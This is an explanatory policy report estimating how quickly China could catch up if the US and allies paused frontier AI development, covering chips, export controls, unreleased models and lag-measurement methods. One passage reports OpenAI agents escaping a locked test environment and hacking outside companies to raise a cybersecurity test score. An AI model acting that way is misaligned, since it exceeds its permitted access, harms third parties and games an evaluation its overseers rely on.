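# How quickly a state outside a frontier AI pause could catch up

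## What it means for one state to stay outside an AI pause

An AI pause is a fixed or indefinite halt to making the most capable AI models more capable. Campaigners, researchers and, lately, some AI companies have discussed one since 2023. A recurring objection is that a capable state, here called the holdout, might decline to join. For example, the United States and its allies might stop at today's frontier, the highest level of AI capability anyone has reached, while China continues. The question is then how many months China would take to reach that frontier.

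The catch-up time is how long a state outside the pause would take to draw level with those that paused. If a rival can do so in two months, a pause leaves little time for safety research or negotiation, while two years would leave a lot of time for both. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a guess of about a year, but any such guess depends on several uncertain quantities, including how many chips China has, how many it can make, and how much of its progress comes from American work.

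### What a frontier model takes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable in existence. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. The research group Epoch AI produces this index by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, OpenAI had an unreleased research system in July 2026 that was more capable than its newest product. The true frontier is therefore somewhat above anything outsiders can test.

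Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text, code and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. They then have it attempt tasks and reinforce whatever worked. Running the finished model is called inference. Training takes computing power, or compute, and so does every answer the model gives a user and every hour it works as an AI agent. Researchers also need compute for the experiments they run to find better methods, as the Center for a New American Security notes (CNAS 2025). A country short of compute therefore has to choose between training a bigger model, serving its customers and researching better methods.

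Compute comes from AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Each processor sits beside high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), put the scale of a leading American training run at about 100,000 chips, with companies moving toward clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. It projected that a single frontier model would need millions by 2030 if the trend held. Even 100,000 chips cost billions of dollars, and a developer must also pay for buildings, electricity and the few researchers who know how to keep such a run from failing.

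Export controls are government limits on selling AI chips, memory or chipmaking tools to named countries, and the relevant ones here are the American controls on China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says they have slowed China substantially but are not an absolute barrier. It adds that controls hurt a whole industry more than any single training run, because a state with too few chips overall can still gather enough of them in one place. CSIS argues that the real test is whether China can concentrate enough compute for one laboratory to match the Americans. The controls also keep changing, so an estimate of catch-up time that assumes they will stay at their present strength is probably too high or too low. On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* set out two courses for Washington, bargaining over the controls with Beijing or enforcing them hard,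 and judged a middle path more likely than either. Two days later, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, described a new Commerce Department chip rule, with more legislation on the way.

### What a pause would stop

The simplest way to design a pause is to restrict how companies use their chips. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could require companies to spend all of their compute on inference for outside customers. This would leave no compute for training or experiments, while users would keep their service and companies would keep their revenue. The project's forecasters identify two ways companies could still make progress. They might generate training data early and store it for the restart, and their human engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

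Chip production and data centre construction continue under a rule like this unless the pause covers them too, so a paused leader may restart with far more compute than it had when it stopped. Safety research is difficult to regulate under a pause because some of it needs a great deal of compute, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability in ways a regulator would find very hard to separate.

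The existing models also stay on sale, so a holdout can keep studying them and training its own models on their outputs until it reaches the level at which the leader stopped. Beyond that level there is nothing left to copy. This is one reason to expect the holdout's progress to slow near the end, and one reason a country that trails by some number of months may need longer than that to catch up.

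### Who stops and who carries on

When a single company pauses, the rivals closest behind it are American, and China matters little. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down by itself, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a way around this in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause among themselves if a model failed.

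In a unilateral national pause, one government halts frontier AI development at every company on its territory. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order this today with almost no preparation. Because the models ahead of China's best are American, such an order would by itself stop most frontier development.

Bringing allies into a pause changes little about which models are paused, but it could slow the holdout. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants tighter controls on chipmaking equipment from both American and allied firms. A coalition that enforced such controls while pausing its own models would slow the holdout as well as stop the leader. The catch-up question concerns this case, in which several states pause and one capable state stays outside.

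Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that most people who discuss a pause mean a mutual one, and cites the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China would sign too. The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement that includes China could gain years and potentially decades, compared with about a year if the United States paused alone. On those figures, one holdout would remove most of the time a pause could gain.

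A slowdown differs from all of these because the leader keeps advancing. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, defines "pacing", now a popular term for a slowdown, as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping research compute, while AI systems stay in use. The AI Futures Project offers versions with specific numbers. One would reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, and another would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Under IFP's proposal, regulators would first specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, and a company would face incentives to move resources elsewhere only if it crossed one of those thresholds. An industry "paced" in this way might still improve much faster than it does today.

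A holdout takes longer to catch up if the leader slows down than if it stops. In an invented example, the holdout starts six units behind and gains one unit a month. It catches up in six months if the leader stops and in twelve if the leader still gains half a unit a month. If the leader gains a full unit a month, the gap never closes. A result for a full pause is therefore the worst case for the leader, and applying it to a mild slowdown overstates how quickly the holdout would catch up.

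### Why China is the main case

China is the closest follower by a wide margin. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one independent index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth as American companies released new models, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba also have models good enough to be compared with the American ones. One specialist told the AP that the gap was "narrow and fragile", and K3's fall from third to ninth in about two months suggests that any measure of the gap depends heavily on its date.

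No state other than the United States and China looks able to reach the frontier soon, because none has enough chips. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Under a fifth has gone to all other countries combined, and many of those are American allies who would presumably join the pause. A newcomer would also have to keep up with rapid growth, since Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity double every nine months. A holdout could still use a third country to rent chips or buy them through intermediaries.

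### How the question came to matter

The first prominent call for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. They said AI development in general could go on. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, but TIME pointed out that the most powerful people in the industry had not signed it. No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months after its release that tech executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

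On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published the next open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures within about a day and later more than 1,300, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it. Zvi Mowshowitz passed on a rough count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff,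 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" if necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. They worried that AI could take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's ability to follow. They also said the obstacle is that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

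Before the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project had called for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, in a plan described in Axios' *First look*. About a week after the letter, it added options for the United States acting alone. IFP responded in August with 23 preparatory measures, from better monitoring of foreign AI to technology for verifying an agreement. On 3 September, a group of state lawmakers urged the labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, in a statement on the New York State Assembly (2026) website. After Amodei published an essay that month asking AI companies to slow down, Altman and Elon Musk voiced similar views, and the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for putting the subject on the agenda of talks between the United States and China.

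Opposition to a pause came just as quickly and focused on China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China. Johnson's claim holds if the catch-up time is short, or if any narrowing of the lead is unacceptable. The AI Futures Project regards a year as enough time to reduce the risk substantially. The disagreement is partly about values, but it is also about how long catching up would take, which can be estimated from evidence.

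### The steps of the estimate

Estimating how quickly China could catch up starts with choosing which lead to measure. The United States can be months ahead in models and years ahead in chips, and its ability to accelerate after a restart is separate from both. The next step is to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. If China closed that gap as fast as the United States once covered the same ground, the catch-up time would equal the current lag.

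Several factors could slow or speed up China's effort to catch up. China has fewer chips than the leader, so the next steps are to count those it owns or can still obtain, and then to project how much processor and memory capacity its own factories can add. Better algorithms speed up progress by getting more out of each chip. The leader's pause slows China to the extent that it has been advancing by learning from American models rather than through its own research. Talent could help or hinder China, depending on how many strong researchers it has and how much of their work AI can take over.

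Those quantities can be used to estimate a range of catch-up times and how much of the lead would remain after pauses of different lengths. They do not settle whether the lead is the right thing to protect. A government might accept a smaller lead if the alternative is to reach a dangerous level of capability before anyone can control it.

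## Three kinds of lead: models, computing power and the ability to restart

The United States has three kinds of lead over China in AI, and during a pause it could lose one while keeping another. The deployed-model lead is the gap between the best American and the best Chinese models that outsiders can use and test. The compute lead is the American advantage in installed AI chips and the supply of new ones. Resumption capacity is how fast the paused companies could advance once they restarted.

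### What a pause does to each lead

The lead in deployed models starts to shrink almost at once, because Chinese developers keep releasing better models while American developers stop making them. It could widen briefly if American companies had models that were finished but not yet released when the pause began, and the rules let them sell those models. Those sales would earn the companies money but also give Chinese developers stronger models to learn from.

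A pause on training does not stop chip production, so the compute lead can survive it. Stanford HAI (2026) put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) and found that it had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI's estimates of where AI chips have gone imply that the American stock is about seven times China's. If both stocks grew by a factor of 3.3 during a one-year pause, the ratio would stay the same but the absolute gap would more than triple. The ratio could also rise. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

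Even if the ratio of computing power between the two sides stays steady, the holdout still gains chips as both sides' stocks grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that both states respect while their compute doubles every six months. With the same gap between the two sides' models in each case, a follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it broke the agreement on the first day, 8.6 months if it did so after a year, and 5.7 months if it did so after two.

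Companies' ability to restart depends on what they still have when the pause ends. They need people who know how to run a very large training job, and some of those people will leave if there is nothing to train. They also need training data, money, and chips in data centres with enough electricity. Their strongest models matter too, because AI now does part of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A company that kept such models could restart quickly even if it had lost some of its staff.

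### Gap, lag and catch-up time

A lead in models can be measured as a capability gap or a calendar lag. The capability gap is the distance between the leader and the holdout on some scale of capability. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the holdout's current level. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on its index (the gap), or four months (the lag).

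Catch-up time can be longer or shorter than the lag. Suppose the leader is 14 points ahead and both sides gain two points a month, so the lag is seven months. If the leader then stops and the holdout keeps gaining two points a month, it catches up in seven months. But suppose only one of those two points came from the holdout's own research, and the other from studying the leader's models. If the second source ended on the day of the pause, the holdout would need 14 months. More likely, it would shrink gradually as less remained to copy. If it shrank in proportion to the gap, the holdout would need a little under ten months.

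The holdout can also catch up in less time than the lag. It may have more chips than the leader had at the same stage, and it may already know methods that the leader had to discover. At 2.8 points a month, the same 14 points would take five months. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 if it has as much compute as the leader. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project as an assumption, so it is not a finding of the model. The comparison still shows how much the catch-up time depends on the follower's chips.

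A change in the leader's speed can also make the lag misleading. If the leader had been gaining four points a month instead of two, the 14-point gap would represent a lag of three and a half months, but a holdout gaining two points a month would still need seven months to close it. Because METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, a short lag in late 2026 may be weaker evidence that China is close than the same lag two years earlier.

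### The models that outsiders cannot see

All of these figures come from models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies have stronger ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "unreleased models" for those that only, or almost only, the developer can use. Anthropic described one, called Model 2, in its August 2026 risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it.

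By October Anthropic had trained two more. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) that the newest, Model 4, scored 178.6 on Anthropic's internal capability index, while the public model Opus 5.5 scored 174.5. Model 4 was around two months ahead if four points on that index represent about as much time as four points on Epoch AI's, which is uncertain. Insiders describe a larger difference. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, and sources told her that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. An average over many benchmarks could miss a large jump in one field, such as mathematical research, where an unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis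 that Anthropic presented in November.

The delay between training and release has varied a lot. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* reports that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, but says that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training. That may not last. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release. Even if the delay stays constant, the gap between a company's internal and public models grows as progress speeds up, because a company that moves twice as fast makes twice as much progress in the months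 before a release.

Outsiders have few ways to correct for this. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to withhold anything that could speed up other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do, and that they would need this information to demand it. Public products may also be a poor guide, since one of the interviewed researchers expected companies to sell cheaper models distilled from a stronger one (trained on its outputs) and never release the original.

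The companies themselves are unsure. Anthropic said in the August report that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

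Unreleased models can put a holdout further behind than a comparison of public models suggests. If the holdout is seven months behind the best public model and the leader has an unreleased model two months further ahead, the holdout is nine months behind the true frontier. The last two months of progress would also be the hardest to make, because a holdout cannot train on the outputs of a model that nobody sells. It could steal the model, which would erase most of the lead in a day. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which would shorten the distance.

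### Level in models, behind in computing power

If a Chinese company matched the best public American model a year into a pause, the number of copies China could run would still depend on its total stock of chips. RAND made this argument in spring 2025, when it predicted that China would probably match American model capabilities that year. Chinese models were still months behind in 2026, but the argument applies just as well to a pause.

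Two countries with the same model would get very different amounts of work out of it if one had much more computing power. RAND, which compares AI systems to "virtual employees", concluded that the United States could field roughly ten times as many of them as China. But it put the American share of computing power at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, which implies a ratio closer to six. Epoch AI's newer shares imply about seven.

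A pause could increase that difference. Gan assumes that a company at full speed uses half of its compute for capability research and 5% for safety, which leaves 45% for customers. If the leader's AI companies have seven million chips, the holdout's have one million, and both sides follow that pattern, the leader serves its customers with seven times as many chips as the holdout. If the leader then has to use all of its chips for customers while the holdout goes on as before, the ratio rises to almost sixteen. The leader would need buyers for the extra capacity, but demand for AI chips already exceeds supply.

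### Chips without companies to use them

The opposite can also happen, where the chips remain but the companies cannot use them. Epoch AI points out that most frontier developers rent the chips they train and run their models on, and it attributes the fast growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to their rapidly rising revenue and funding. Much of that funding comes from investors who expect better models, which a pause would postpone.

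Suppose the leading country has seven million chips and the holdout has one million. The leading country's frontier companies rent three million of its chips, but during the pause their investors lose patience. The companies cancel contracts, and the owners of the chips rent them to banks, film studios and drug companies instead. After 18 months the frontier companies have only one million chips, the same number as the holdout, although their country still has seven times as many as the holdout. When the pause ends, the companies have to outbid other customers for chips, hire back researchers and restart data centre projects that they abandoned. If orders for new chips have also fallen, the country's compute lead itself will start to shrink a year or two later.

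A collapse on this scale is unlikely if companies can keep selling their existing models, as they could under the AI Futures Project's proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic also start with a large lead in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what those two earn from AI. The risk is greater in an open-ended pause, because investors can wait more easily when they know the restart date.

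### Would everyone gather at the same line?

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Some readers objected that such a pause would give up the American lead. If nobody may build anything stronger than a given model, China will keep working until it matches that model, and others may follow. Plan A also makes AI research public, so gaining a new lead would be hard. If the agreement then collapsed, dozens of laboratories might be ready to race for superintelligence instead of one or two.

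The objection is right that the lead in deployed models would disappear. It is weaker on what happens next, because laboratories with equal models but unequal numbers of chips would advance at different speeds. In the scenario, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with some 200 million, and it needs more than a decade to reach superintelligence even though it can read the published research. A state that openly stayed outside a pause would be in a much better position. It could use all of its chips, would trail the United States in computing power by a factor of about seven rather than several hundred, and would have no reason to stop at the pause's limit.

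This reply to the objection assumes that progress depends mainly on compute. In the discussion of Plan A, one participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another thought that researchers would probably find and publish a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If that happened, a large stock of chips would protect the leader much less, and the objection would be largely correct.

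### Which lead matters for which fear

People who worry about losing the lead to China fear different things. For cyberattacks and weapons, the strongest model matters most, whether or not it is on sale. Acharya and Delaney say in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that abilities such as cyberoffence and biological weapons design appear first in internal models. A holdout whose model reaches a dangerous level has those abilities however many chips the leader owns, although the holdout's own chips limit how widely it can use them. Economic strength depends more on how many copies of a good model a country can run.

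Which state reaches superhuman AI first depends more on how fast each moves after the restart than on which is ahead when it happens. In Gan's model, a follower overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause, but the original leader is still the first to reach AI better than the top human experts.

| Fear | Lead that matters most | What a pause does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and military use | The lead in models, including unreleased ones | Shrinks from the start, and disappears at once if the holdout steals the best model |
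| Loss of economic strength | The compute lead | Holds or grows as long as the leader keeps adding chips |
| A rival reaching superhuman AI first | Resumption capacity, supported by the compute lead | Depends on the staff, data, models, funding and electricity the companies keep |

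## Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones

The simplest way to convert AI models' test scores into a lag in months is to take the best Chinese model and look up when an American model first scored as well.

Epoch AI measured the lag for every day from 2023 to late 2025 using its Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day, it took the best Chinese model available and found the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The 14-month lag occurred in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

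A Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one, so the measured lag depends on whether the analyst compares it with the American model just above it or the one just below. The analyst can instead fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure the time between the American line reaching a given score and the Chinese line reaching it. Trend lines are less affected by individual releases, but they also hide a real change of pace until several more models have appeared.

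The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses trend lines to measure the gap. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and said that the American frontier tends to lead by about eight months.

Both organisations combine their benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. In CAISI's version each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

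p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer searches for the values of each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty that best fit all the results. Epoch AI's version also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models of similar ability, and it can score models that were not all run on the same benchmarks.

Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones for January to May 2026. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. Epoch AI found a lag of four months, using a generous definition of a tie. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.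 Epoch AI's earlier figure for open models, covering 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the four-month figure doesn't show that China was catching up.

### Why a gap of 3% can be half a year

Several widely quoted measures put the two countries almost level. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7% in March, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it was about 3%, after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

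These percentages are compatible with a lag of six months or more. A percentage difference is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which leaderboard ratings lack. Stanford's figure compares Claude Opus 4.6, at 1,503 points, with the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0, about 40 points lower. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would change no ranking but would cut the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%. If these are Elo ratings, the usual kind for such leaderboards, a 40-point lead means the stronger model wins about 56% of direct comparisons.

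A small percentage gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can also represent months of progress. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In early 2026, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by eight points, or about 5% of the leading score, but the American frontier had taken around six months to rise by that much.

Tests that have become too easy also shrink the percentage gap. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three competition mathematics tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. The two models look nearly equal on these tests because neither has much room to do better. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%.

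CAISI's formula shows how one difference in ability can produce both results. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 about 460 points above V4 Pro. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time. On an easy task V4 Pro solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 would reach 99.8%. An average over many easy tests would therefore show near parity between models eight months apart. It would also show the gap closing as the leader approached 100%, even if the leader kept improving as fast as before.

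### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, one week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing company, ranked K3 third on its Intelligence Index, with a score 13 points higher than that of Moonshot's previous model, K2.6.

The result surprised people who had expected a longer lead. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to come this close for another six months. American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that lead might have collapsed. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* gives the lowest estimate in its headline. It cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute,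 who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag.

A lag of a couple of weeks is hard to defend, because K3 did not match the models released just before it. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity or the handling of very long documents. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

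scaling01 estimated K3's ECI score at 155.5 from early results by Moonshot and Epoch AI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-5.6 Sol, the best public American model at the time, at 162. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by about 15.5 points a year since April 2024, or 1.3 points a month. At that rate, the 6.5-point gap between the two models is a lag of five months.

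Epoch AI's 90% interval for the pace is 13 to 18 points a year, which would put the lag between 4.3 and 6 months. The estimate of K3's score adds more uncertainty. Its 90% interval is 153.9 to 158.2, which at the central pace gives a lag of 6.3 months at the low end and 2.9 months at the high end.

Other methods give similar estimates. Matching K3 to the American models just below and just above it gave scaling01 a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and fitting trend lines gave 6.1 months. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated a lag of at least four months, with a median guess of six. He also expected K3 to do worse in practical use than on benchmarks.

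The Artificial Analysis index gives much shorter lags for the same models. Using it, scaling01 estimated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months for K3. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, matches earlier Chinese models to the first closed model with the same score on that index. Its results can be compared with CAISI's, including those in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Chinese model, 2026 | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag by item response theory |
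|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 2.2 months | 8 months (CAISI's tests) |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 3.4 months | 6 months (CAISI's tests) |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months (ECI) |

Artificial Analysis sets its index's benchmark weights by hand, and in July it gave 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Chinese companies are strong in both, so the index is a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness, as scaling01 says, but a weaker guide to general capability. The right-hand column is a better starting point for estimating catch-up time, because a state outside the pause would have to match the leader in mathematics, research and cyber operations as well as in office work and coding.

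All of these lags are backward-looking. scaling01 also extended the Chinese trend line and expected it to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with an estimated score of 161, in March 2027. That would be 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, almost twice the backward lag.

### The gap in November and December 2026

The gap widened in the autumn as American companies released several stronger models. On 8 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

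Huxiu compares this 18-point gap with a gap of only four points in January, but Artificial Analysis changed its index in between. Non-public questions now carry 60% of the weight, and complex agent tasks carry 55%. The new version is clearly harder, since Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave K3 57 points in July and no Chinese model now scores above 47. A fairer comparison covers only the last month or so, in which the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that using a single set of benchmarks for all years would also be a mistake, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

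The ECI gives a rough estimate of the lag in months. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record of 174 and shares the top of the index with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so using either gives nearly the same result. If the best Chinese model were still K3, at 155.5, the gap would be 18.5 points. Dividing by the old pace of 1.3 points a month gives 14 months, but this is too long because the frontier has sped up. The best public score rose from 159 to 174 between April and November, about two points a month. It is safer to look up when an American model first reached K3's level. That was in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, so the lag in early December would be ten months.

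Ten months is an upper limit, because newer Chinese models are presumably better than K3. If the best of them is three points better, it matches GPT-5.5, which came out in late April, and the lag is seven and a half months. If it is five points better, as Moonshot's past rate of improvement would predict, it matches Claude Fable 5 and the lag is six months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months in late November.

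### What distorts the measurements

The lag between Chinese and American models falls on the day a strong Chinese model appears, then grows by a day every day until the next one. In Epoch AI's data for 2025, the best Chinese score was 145.3 in July and had not improved by the middle of December, so the lag grew by almost five months. In that time no Chinese model passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April. A measurement from the week of K3's release will therefore understate the typical lag, and one taken just before the next big Chinese release will overstate it. An average over many days is more reliable.

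Measuring from American release dates understates the gap, because companies finish models well before the public can use them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. The public got Claude Fable 5, which scores about the same, in June. A Chinese model that matched Fable 5 in December would be six months behind the public release but more than nine months behind Anthropic's internal use. Longer safety testing at American companies may account for about a month of such delays, scaling01 estimates.

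Developers can also train a model to do well on the tests. This is easiest with public benchmarks, because their questions, or very similar ones, can end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that the open models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. CAISI found the same pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model matched two-month-old American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but only matched the older GPT-5 on CAISI's suite, which includes private tests.

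Kimi K3 is a partial exception. On AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work with thousands of input files, Artificial Analysis gave it 1,543 points, second only to Claude Fable 5 with 1,574. K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. So adding four months to every Chinese result from a public test would be wrong, although private tests deserve more weight where they exist.

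The people who publish these figures often have a stake in them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own, and notes that Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap when CAISI showed a widening one. The warning is fair, since CAISI is a government body measuring its own country's lead. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and its next major evaluation put the lag at six months, down from eight. Chinese developers have the opposite interest. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua University researcher quoted in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at two to three months.

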